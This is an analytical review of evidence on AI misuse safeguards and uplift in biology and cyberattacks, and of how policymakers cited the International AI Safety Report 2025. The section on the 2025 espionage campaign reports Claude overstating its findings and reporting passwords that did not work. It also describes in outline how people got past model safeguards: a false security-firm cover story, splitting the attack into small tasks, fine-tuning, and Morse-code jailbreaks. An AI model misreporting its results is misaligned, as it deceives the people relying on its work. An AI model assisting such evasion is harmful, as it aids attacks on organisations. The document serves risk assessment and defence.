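| Completed it, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two groups differed by only one person on the main measure, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times it. The result is therefore no evidence that AI made people perform worse, and only weak evidence that it did not help. There is some sign of a benefit in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing). The AI group succeeded at this about six days sooner on average, though the difference in success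 rates was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet, then by this estimate about 28 could do so with AI, but the true number might be from 15 to 52. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86 per cent. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

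Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models that do well on written tests helped so little in practice. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner may not notice the mistake. When participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

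The trial was too small for the difficulty of its tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. One of its funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, commented on the design but had no authority over it.

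The findings give little support to the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. They are less relevant to Brent and McKelvey's concern about motivated users. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and they could not work on the tasks outside their sessions. A determined person could spend a year on the problem, or already have some of the skills. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project.

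Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Specialised biology models have since reduced some of the errors that held participants back, and people are becoming more practised at using AI. The 2.6-fold upper limit applies to the models and novices tested over eight weeks that summer.

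## The evidence on cyberattacks

An AI model can carry out many steps of a cyberattack as well as explain them, because the work happens mostly on computers, whereas making a biological weapon requires much work by hand in a laboratory. Section 2.1.3 of the International AI Safety Report 2025 finds that attackers were beginning to use general-purpose AI, which presented "growing but currently limited risks". Models could complete cyber tasks of low and medium complexity but could not beat human experts, and no published system had broken into a real network on its own.

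Section 2.1.3 is about what models can do. It has no test of whether refusals and filters stop people who ask for help with an attack.

### What the early tests measured

The largest jump in performance between models in section 2.1.3 is on material from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to a chart caption, OpenAI's o1 autonomously detected 79 per cent of the vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) in this material, while GPT-4o detected 21 per cent. Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks (2024) obtained these results in *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark*, using a modified copy of Nginx, a widely used web server, that contained 14 deliberate flaws.

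The same chart shows results from two sets of "capture the flag" tasks, in which competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 such tasks from professional-level competitions. OpenAI assembled its own set for the o1 system card.

| Test | What the model had to do | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
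| AI Cyber Challenge material (Ristea and colleagues) | Write an input that triggers a flaw in code it was given | GPT-4o: 3 of 14 (21%) | o1-preview: 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Cybench (Zhang and colleagues) | Retrieve the flag | Claude 3 Opus: 4 of 40 (10%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| High-school competition tasks (OpenAI) | Retrieve the flag | GPT-4o: 20% | o1-preview: 43% |

"Detected" overstates the first result, because Ristea and colleagues gave each model the files that contained the flaw, repaired the other flaws and named the type of error to produce. The model then had up to eight attempts, and saw the outcome of each failure before trying again. A real attacker would first have to find the right files. The jump also occurred in only one model, as the October 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet triggered only three and two flaws respectively. The paper itself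 gives o1-preview's score as 64.71 per cent, because it divides by 17 although three of the numbered flaws were missing from the published code.

Cybench, by Zhang and colleagues, measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, although most attempts at the easier tasks succeeded. This is a demanding standard because it uses the fastest team in a professional competition. Bengio also cites research in which models did about as well as people who had around 35 minutes per task. The two results are compatible if those people were slower than the fastest competition teams.

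The 43 per cent figure is a poor measure of danger, because OpenAI did not use the high-school tasks in its risk evaluations and had exempted them from its rule that tasks must require non-trivial exploitation. With 12 attempts at each task, the final o1-preview solved none of the university-level tasks and 7.3 per cent of the professional ones. OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk as low.

These tests also suggest that trained refusals rarely hindered the models. The final safety-trained o1-preview scored about the same as the version without safety training, whereas in biology the safety-trained models consistently refused some questions. Ristea and colleagues worded their request as help for someone repairing the software, but o1-preview still refused at one point, possibly in reaction to its own comments on an earlier failure.

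Scores like these can understate the help a model gives, because they count a near miss as a failure. On one Nginx flaw, GPT-4o wrote an input long enough to cause the error but chose the wrong type of request, and changing one word would have made it work. Bengio points out that a person with moderate experience could often make such a correction. Scores can also overstate ability when a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. Both research teams chose recent tasks to reduce this problem.

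### State-sponsored groups

The International AI Safety Report 2025 says that state-sponsored hacking groups used general-purpose AI to translate technical papers, analyse published vulnerabilities and research satellite communication protocols. They also used it to write and correct scripts and to develop ways for malware to avoid detection. This evidence comes from company research, so it may miss attackers who ran open-weight models privately.

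Most of these uses resemble ordinary office work. A request to translate a paper on satellites contains nothing for a filter to flag, so an attacker would not need a jailbreak to make it. The evidence establishes that serious attackers found AI worth using, but it is much weaker on whether AI made their attacks more successful, and section 2.1.3 contains no estimate of that effect.

### Requests that serve both attackers and defenders

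A developer might ask a model to find a flaw in a web server's code and write an input that triggers it. The input proves that the flaw is real and lets the developer check that a repair works. An attacker could send an identical request. DARPA's competition required entrants to supply a triggering input as proof of each flaw, because writing exploits is a normal part of defence.

The two users differ in who owns the system and whether the owner has agreed to the test, and the model usually cannot verify either. A filter for chemical weapons can forbid certain subjects with little effect on most customers. A filter that blocked every request to exploit a flaw would stop much of the work of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Bengio describes reducing offensive abilities without compromising defensive uses as a critical challenge.

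Refusals may also hurt defenders more than attackers. A criminal can switch to an open-weight model that rarely refuses hacking tasks, but a company whose policies restrict it to an approved commercial service may have to accept the refusal.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. Bengio expects the balance to tip towards attackers only if AI automates tasks needed for attack but not the corresponding defences, or if attackers can use the best systems and some defenders cannot. A hospital with old equipment and a small security budget could easily be one of those defenders. Even a defender who finds a flaw has to repair it without disrupting the service. The Heartbleed vulnerability continued to expose systems for weeks after a repair was available.

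Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. Google's Big Sleep system found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which was then fixed. AI can also help chip designers find weaknesses before production, when they are easier to correct.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The finding that no published system had carried out a real intrusion on its own may have held for less than a year. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

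Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it extracted. The operators stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from mapping a network to attacking it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This estimate is rough because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests and does not define a unit of tactical work.

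The attackers evaded Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless separately. The cover story was plausible because real security firms make the same requests. Monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over the next ten days, but too late to prevent some of the intrusions. The company has since improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

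Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several outside experts doubted the account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces other organisations could look for on their own systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe the attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

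Other critics questioned whether the attack was new, or why Anthropic had publicised it. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cited researchers who had found that AI agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input, and who thought agents were little better at automating attacks than tools that had existed for decades. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open source models out of existence, The Stack reported in *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

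The lack of published traces is the most serious objection, because without them outsiders cannot check how much Claude did or who was behind the campaign. The objection about old tools is weaker, because Anthropic reports that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open source tools, and it claims that an AI operated them. LeCun's argument concerns the company's motives and does not address the facts.

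Most of the doubts are about how autonomous the attack was. Showing that the safeguards failed requires only the more modest claim that attackers got real help from a model trained to refuse it. Companies usually have no interest in inventing failures of their own safeguards, although reporting this one also advertised how capable the model was.

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

AISI has since measured autonomy under controlled conditions, using a simulated attack it built called "The Last Ones". The model has to carry out a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the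 next best model.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much by chance more than a third of the time. However, the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

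These results far exceed the 11-minute limit of late 2024. The comparison is loose because 11 minutes was the recorded time of a competition's fastest team and 20 hours is an estimate, but the difference in method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI can no longer measure them well with this set of tasks, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

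The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but it cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Neither post states whether the model's refusals and filters were on. The results therefore measure capability and are not evidence that anyone circumvented a safeguard.

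Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that some of them argue GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview in various cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its release. The absence of a catastrophe could mean either that such models add little against defended networks or that GPT-5.5's safeguards kept most attackers from using its full abilities.

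### The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two years after rating o1's cyber risk as low, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI revised its framework between the two ratings, so they are not directly comparable.

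Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some answers in training, so it assembled 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

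For the published benchmark results, OpenAI used the access it plans to give defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers, on the default settings, would face tighter safeguards. The rating describes Astra's capability, and the public version may not provide the same help.

OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the share not refused fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, which are only one of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out on 3 September, adds that the model refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

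OpenAI is trying to handle the dual-use problem by giving different users different access. It argues that advanced models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It planned to give a small group of testers Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, then widen access for defensive work through Daybreak Blue.

The safeguards may also mistakenly interrupt other customers' legitimate work, including long tasks and some unrelated to cyber security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but tasks that run through another company's software stop. OpenAI expects more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately intends, and gives no figure for how often they happen. Restricted access could favour defenders over attackers, provided the hospitals and small firms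 Bengio was concerned about can get it too.

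## How the report weighed weak safeguards against uncertain harm

A model that could help with a cyberattack or a weapon is dangerous only if people who want that help can get past its safeguards, and if the help then makes harm more likely. The International AI Safety Report 2025 has findings on both points, but expresses much more confidence in those about safeguards than in those about harm.

### Firm on safeguards, cautious on harm

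Section 3.2.1, on the technical obstacles to managing risk, contains the report's firmest wording on safeguards. Bengio writes there that users have "consistently" circumvented the safeguards of leading models "with relative ease", through prompts or simple changes to the model. In one case, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on only ten examples of harmful text undid its safeguards.

The report is less definite about harm. Its key findings describe scams and fake intimate images as well-established harms, but say evidence is "gradually emerging" for other risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

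The gap in confidence exists partly because the two findings require different evidence. A researcher can prove that a safeguard can fail with one successful jailbreak. Showing added harm would require establishing who is attempting attacks, how often they succeed, and how often they would have succeeded anyway.

The report links the two findings mainly through cross-references. The section on cyberattacks ends by referring readers to the sections on risk assessment, model training and monitoring, and the section on weapons also refers them to risk assessment. Section 3.4.1 gives weapons and cyberattacks as examples of what safeguards should prevent and refers back to the evidence on each. Readers still have to work out for themselves what the two bodies of evidence imply together.

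Section 2.1.4 reports that OpenAI's o1 often produced better plans for biological threats than experts did. Section 3.2.1 reports that users subverted o1's safety training within days of its release, and that researchers publicised a reliable jailbreak within three weeks. The report does not connect these results. Together they suggest that the refusals meant to stop the public from getting dangerous biological information from o1 could fail quickly, although section 3.2.1 does not specify whether the jailbreaks worked on questions about weapons.

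### Why there is no combined estimate

Neither the executive summary nor the sections on cyberattacks, weapons, open-weight models, risk assessment and model training combine the findings on weak safeguards and uncertain harm into an estimate of risk. Bengio comes closest in section 3.4.1, where he writes that it is unclear how widely people use jailbreaks to cause harm outside research. He also connects the two findings in section 3.2.1, where he writes that the irreversible release of an open-weight model could be a concern if the model adds risk compared with alternatives such as web search. He does not say how large that added risk might be.

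The 2025 report defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Some nuclear regulators require reactor operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set threshold. For general-purpose AI, however, Bengio explains that nobody has a fully validated, systematic way to assess either probability or severity. Test results cannot yield reliable figures without strong assumptions about how people will use a model, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to predict them well. He also lists the difficulty of combining results from different kinds of evaluation among the main gaps in the evidence.

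### An illustration of the missing step

A simple formula, which does not come from the 2025 report, shows how the two findings would fit together:

added successes = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguard × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people each attempt an attack. Those who get past the safeguard use the model, and the others rely on web search and whatever else they have. Without the model, 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed, compared with 0.2 per cent with it. If 90 per cent of people get past the safeguard, the model adds 0.9 successes (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.001). If 10 per cent do, it adds 0.1.

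The table adds two other invented success rates.

| Success rate with the model | Added successes if 10% get past | Added successes if 90% get past |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the same as without it) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 8.1 |

If the model does not improve the success rate, no safeguard makes a difference. A strong safeguard around a very helpful model can let through as much harm as a weak safeguard around a less helpful one, since both combinations give 0.9.

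Studies of jailbreaks estimate the chance of getting past a safeguard, and studies of uplift estimate the difference AI makes to success rates. Neither measures risk by itself. There is very little public evidence on the number of attempts, and Bengio notes that the right way to manage misuse depends on how skilled real attackers are.

The formula leaves out deterrence. A strong safeguard could reduce the number of attempts as well as the number that succeed, because people who expect a company to block them and report them to the police may never try. A model with a reputation for helping anyone might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

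It also doesn't account for detection. A blocked request may leave a record that leads the company to close the account or helps investigators find the user. Even someone who gets past the filter may be caught before finishing, which would lower the success rate of people who use the model.

The formula also leaves out severity, counting a poisoning that injures one person and a release that starts a pandemic as one success each. A 0.1 increase in the expected number of pandemics would be far worse than 8.1 extra minor poisonings.

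Finally, the formula assumes that people who get past the safeguard gain as much from the model as anyone else would. But the best jailbreakers may already be skilled attackers who need less help. The model may also give worse answers once jailbroken, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, so the relevant success rate is the one people achieve with the jailbroken model.

Researchers could avoid some of these assumptions by testing the whole process at once. They could give three groups internet access, with no model for the first group, a model with its normal safeguards for the second, and the same model without safeguards for the third. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the protected model helps, and comparing the last two would show how much help the safeguards prevent. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o had roughly these groups, but participants only answered written questions.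 The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had no group using models with their safety classifiers switched on.

### Marginal risk as a test

The difference in success rates in the formula is a simple version of marginal risk, which the 2025 report uses mainly to judge open-weight models. Bengio reports a "high-level consensus" that this is how to evaluate the risks of openness, and says it helps keep restrictions proportionate. Much of the thinking comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues. Kapoor was also a writer of the 2025 report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

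They propose a framework for assessing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarises in six steps:

1. Specify the threat, such as who would misuse the model and how.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk from releasing the weights.
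5. Analyse how difficult it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Because of the steps on defences, a harmful output alone does not establish added risk. For example, a model may write a convincing fraudulent email, but the email still has to get past the recipient's spam filter.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and often found steps missing. They concluded that these studies were, on their own, "insufficient evidence" of increased marginal risk, but added that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed. In their own analysis of two kinds of misuse, they found that open models added little risk in one, where several defences were available, and considerable risk in the other, where good defences seemed hard to find.

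The test does not always favour openness. Bengio contrasts chatbots from 2023, which early studies found did not significantly increase biosecurity risks, with open image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Several studies found that releasing these generators led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

The result also depends on the baseline. In the invented example, suppose an open-weight model raises the success rate to 0.2 per cent and everyone can remove its refusals. Compared with web search, the model adds one success per 1,000 attempts. An equally capable closed model that only 10 per cent of people can jailbreak adds 0.1, so releasing the weights adds 0.9 compared with keeping them private. If a similar open-weight model is already available, the release adds nothing. A developer and a critic could reach opposite conclusions from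 the same data by choosing different baselines.

### How small increments add up

Small increases can each pass the test and still add up to a large one. Suppose ten open-weight models are released in turn, and each raises the success rate by 0.1 percentage points over the one before. Each release adds only one success per 1,000 attempts, but together they add ten.

Bengio calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, citing work that another of the report's writers, Elizabeth Seger, co-wrote for the think tank Demos. He argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate, so that they can judge each release against it as well as against the previous model. This is sound in principle, but he notes that the choice of limit is often left to AI companies. Better defences could also keep marginal risk low as models improve. If a hospital can repair its systems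 faster, for example, a more capable hacking model may not produce more successful attacks.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that Kapoor and colleagues' framework gives steps for assessing added risk but no exact criteria. Two assessors could follow all six steps and still disagree about whether the added risk was acceptable.

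*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts the case for comparing models with existing tools, but finds that most evaluations don't do this systematically. It also argues that a comparison made at release cannot settle how much harm will follow. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Better reasoning makes misuse more feasible if a model remains easy to jailbreak, and people can weaken its protections further by fine-tuning it. The framework recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation. These are good reasons to repeat the comparison and set a limit on total risk, rather than to abandon the comparison.

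### The evidence dilemma

Good estimates of marginal risk may arrive too late to be useful. In Bengio's account of the evidence dilemma, some risks emerge suddenly, as when cheating with AI in schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for conclusive evidence would have had little time to change its exams. But a government that acts early may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures. Decision-makers also may not know whether a risk has already emerged.

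Bengio describes two approaches that may reduce the dilemma. In one, a company promises to add specific safeguards if a model develops a specific ability. Anthropic, for instance, had committed to several layers of defence once a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in making or obtaining weapons of mass destruction. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this through "safety cases", structured arguments that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use.

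Weak safeguards are a problem for both approaches. A promise to add protection helps only if tests detect a dangerous ability in time and the protection then works. Bengio reports that safety evaluations were not yet thorough enough to support the commitments companies had made. A safety case can be based on the claim that a model is incapable of serious harm, but if the model is capable of it, the case has to rely on safeguards, which is difficult when people keep finding new ways around them.

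### Acting early or waiting

Bengio was more direct about this choice than the 2025 report in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published at the launch of the 2026 edition. He said AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. He gave the espionage campaign that used Claude Code as an example, arguing that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

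The formula shows why this combination would be worrying. If 90 per cent of attackers get past the safeguards and a new model raises their success rate from 0.2 to 1 per cent, the added successes rise from 0.9 to 8.1 even though the safeguards haven't changed. o1 came only four months after GPT-4o and did much better on several tests of biology and hacking. If a model is open-weight, a government that waits for evidence of harm also loses the chance to prevent its release.

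But a jump in test scores does not necessarily produce a similar jump in successful attacks. Novices in Hong and colleagues' trial did no better on the main measure with AI, even though the models scored well on written tests. AISI's tests on biological misuse also showed that safeguards have not stayed uniformly weak. And some of the new evidence Bengio had in mind does not show that people can cause more harm with a jailbroken model. He told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but the article's examples are deception, cheating and models' awareness of their situation.

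The case for restraint starts from Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between a dangerous output and added risk. If jailbroken answers give attackers no real help, a government that restricts models based on jailbreak rates alone could deprive researchers and small firms of useful tools without preventing any attacks.

This is a strong argument against treating a safeguard's failure as a measure of harm. It is a weaker argument for waiting for more evidence, because insufficient evidence of added risk does not show that there is none, and Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that it does. Biological weapons are the hardest case, because complete public evidence may never become available, or may do so only after an attack. Asking for direct evidence is more reasonable for cyberattacks, which researchers can safely test on simulated networks.

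The standard of evidence should also depend on whether a decision can be reversed. A company can relax an unnecessary filter, but it cannot recall published weights. Delaying a release leaves researchers and small firms without the model, but the developer can still publish the weights later.

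## How governments, campaigners and critics cited the findings

Some people cite the International AI Safety Report 2025 as a trustworthy general account of AI and its risks. A minister can praise the report in this way without accepting, or even noticing, its findings on jailbreaks. Others cite the specific finding that people can get past safeguards, and only these citations show how people interpreted that finding.

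The International AI Safety Report 2025 found that current methods do not "reliably" prevent unsafe outputs, though some may usually work. Citations that omit "reliably" make the finding sound more alarming. The report also said that attackers need "low to moderate effort" to get around safeguards, and leaving this out makes the finding sound less alarming. It is unclear how widely people use jailbreaks to cause harm outside research, or how much AI helps novices make weapons.

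### Endorsements by governments

The earliest government comment on the report is its own foreword, written by Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary. They call the report a "landmark" and the foundation for discussions at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. They present safety mainly as a condition for using AI more widely, because it creates trust. They acknowledge that experts disagree about where AI is heading, but do not mention that safeguards can fail. They wrote the foreword before the summit, so it records what they hoped for and is not evidence that negotiators used the findings.

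The UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* is similarly general, listing the question of which techniques can reduce AI's risks without answering it. In February 2025 the government added translations of the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The summary states that attackers can circumvent safeguards with low to moderate effort, but readers who rely on a translation will miss two qualifications in the body of the report: leading systems resist most published jailbreaks, and nobody knows how widely people use jailbreaks to cause harm.

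Australia's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists "hacking help" among the risks and better safeguards among the remedies, but does not indicate how easily people can get round existing safeguards. Both pages are short introductions to a long document, and neither is inaccurate on this point. However, they do not show that either government has accepted the findings on safeguards.

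### California's report on frontier AI

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, and asked three experts to help the state develop a better approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out principles for future laws without supporting or opposing any particular bill.

They "build directly upon" the International AI Safety Report to describe AI's capabilities and risks. They quote its account of the evidence dilemma in full and adopt its three categories of risk. They also keep its distinction between harms with established evidence, such as scams, and those with growing but unclear evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

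However, Bommasani and colleagues leave the findings on safeguards out of their summary. Its closest statement is that models cannot "reliably and consistently" avoid making false statements, which is about accuracy, not misuse. In a later passage on how researchers should report flaws, they note that a jailbreak for one model can work on many others, and argue that researchers need a way to alert every affected company. They cite a different paper for this.

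The summary also gets a timeline wrong. According to Bengio, some experts thought AI could lead to society-wide harm "within the next few years", but the California version says "within the next few months". This is probably a slip, since nothing in the surrounding text explains the change, but it could matter to a legislator deciding whether to act this year or wait for better evidence.

On weapons, Bommasani and colleagues go further than Bengio did. They write that evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks "for novices" had grown, even in the three months since their draft of March 2025. Their evidence comes largely from the companies. OpenAI expected that its models would soon be able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They also cite a result in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent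 of expert virologists. This evidence justified more concern, but none of it measured what novices could do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues later ran a trial that did, using models from mid-2025, and found no clear benefit on their main measure.

### What California did with the evidence dilemma

Bengio leaves policymakers to choose between acting early and waiting. Bommasani and colleagues propose a third option, passing laws that produce the missing evidence. Companies would publish more about their safety practices, outside researchers would get legal protection for testing models, and a public body would collect reports of harm.

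They make a good case that this information is missing. On a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing how their models affect society. Some companies' terms of service also prohibit safety research, so a researcher who tests a safeguard by trying to get past it may lose access to the model. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for such work.

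If companies had to report serious misuse, a regulator could begin to count how often people use jailbreaks to cause harm, which could help fill a gap that Bengio identified. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign that used Claude Code is the kind of report such a system might collect. The system would still not capture misuse that companies fail to detect, or attacks that use open-weight models on private computers.

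Bommasani and colleagues use history to argue that governments need not wait for harm to occur. Robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the United States did not require a warning on cigarette packets until 1966, and tobacco companies spent those years publicly casting doubt on findings that their own research supported. The comparison is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know. It is less useful for judging how dangerous jailbreaks are, because the tobacco companies were hiding existing evidence, while much of the evidence on AI and weapons does not exist yet. The researchers say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

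Their comparison with seat belts has a similar limitation. They conclude that regulation can work well when it leaves a technology's main purpose intact, as a seat belt does by saving lives without stopping a car from carrying people. Safeguards against misuse do not always meet this condition, since a filter against hacking can also block legitimate security tests.

The evidence dilemma clearly influenced this argument, because Bommasani and colleagues state that the gaps in evidence motivated their proposals. There is no comparable sign that the findings on safeguards influenced it. One of their principles, that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, fits those findings well, but they could equally have drawn it from aviation and medicine, their models for reporting harm.

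The California report is also not an independent check on Bengio's. Rishi Bommasani and Deborah Raji helped write both, and Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers on both. Bengio reviewed the California draft.

### The Singapore research agenda

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical research on AI safety. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), uses the findings on safeguards much more directly than the California report does. It takes the idea of defence in depth from the International AI Safety Report and links each of its chapters to a section of that report. The chapter on building trustworthy systems corresponds to section 3.4.1, which covers jailbreaks, and the chapter on control to section 3.4.2, which covers monitoring.

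According to the chapter on building systems, modern AI is "still routinely able to be successfully attacked", for instance with jailbreaks. The quoted sentence has no citation of its own and doesn't specify how much effort an attack takes. "Routinely" is strong, but no stronger than "consistently" in section 3.2.1 of Bengio's report.

The Morse code example is more misleading. The contributors describe a recent system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a weakness that people discovered only after its release. Morse code also appears in Bengio's table of jailbreaks, but his caption adds that the leading systems had come to resist most of the methods listed. Without that qualification, a reader might assume the trick still works on leading systems.

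The contributors are more cautious in what they say about weapons. They explain what an uplift study is and say some companies have tested whether AI helps people plan biological attacks, but they do not claim that it does. They add that current tests cannot rule out a particular harmful capability. This is similar to Bengio's view that large-scale risks were becoming harder to rule out.

The main use of the findings was to identify problems for researchers to work on:

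- Adversarial training needs to become more effective, because jailbreaks keep succeeding.
- Open-weight models need protections that survive fine-tuning. Attackers can often undo the existing ones with a few dozen steps of training on harmful data. One idea is to teach a model harmless but incorrect information about dangerous subjects.
- Closed models need protection from distillation, in which someone trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers. This can copy the model's abilities without its developer's consent, and attackers can also use the copy to prepare attacks on the original.
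- Monitoring has to catch people who disguise their requests or spread them over several accounts, without blocking researchers who are looking for flaws.

Leaving out the uncertainty about real-world use does little harm for this purpose, because a researcher trying to improve a safeguard needs to know that attacks work, not how many criminals use them. The omission would be more serious in a proposal to ban a type of model, because the case for a ban depends on how much harm it would prevent. The contributors deliberately left policy research out of their agenda.

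They also overstated the International AI Safety Report's official standing by describing it as "backed by 33 governments". The number probably comes from the 33 members of its Expert Advisory Panel, but nominating a member did not commit a government to the findings.

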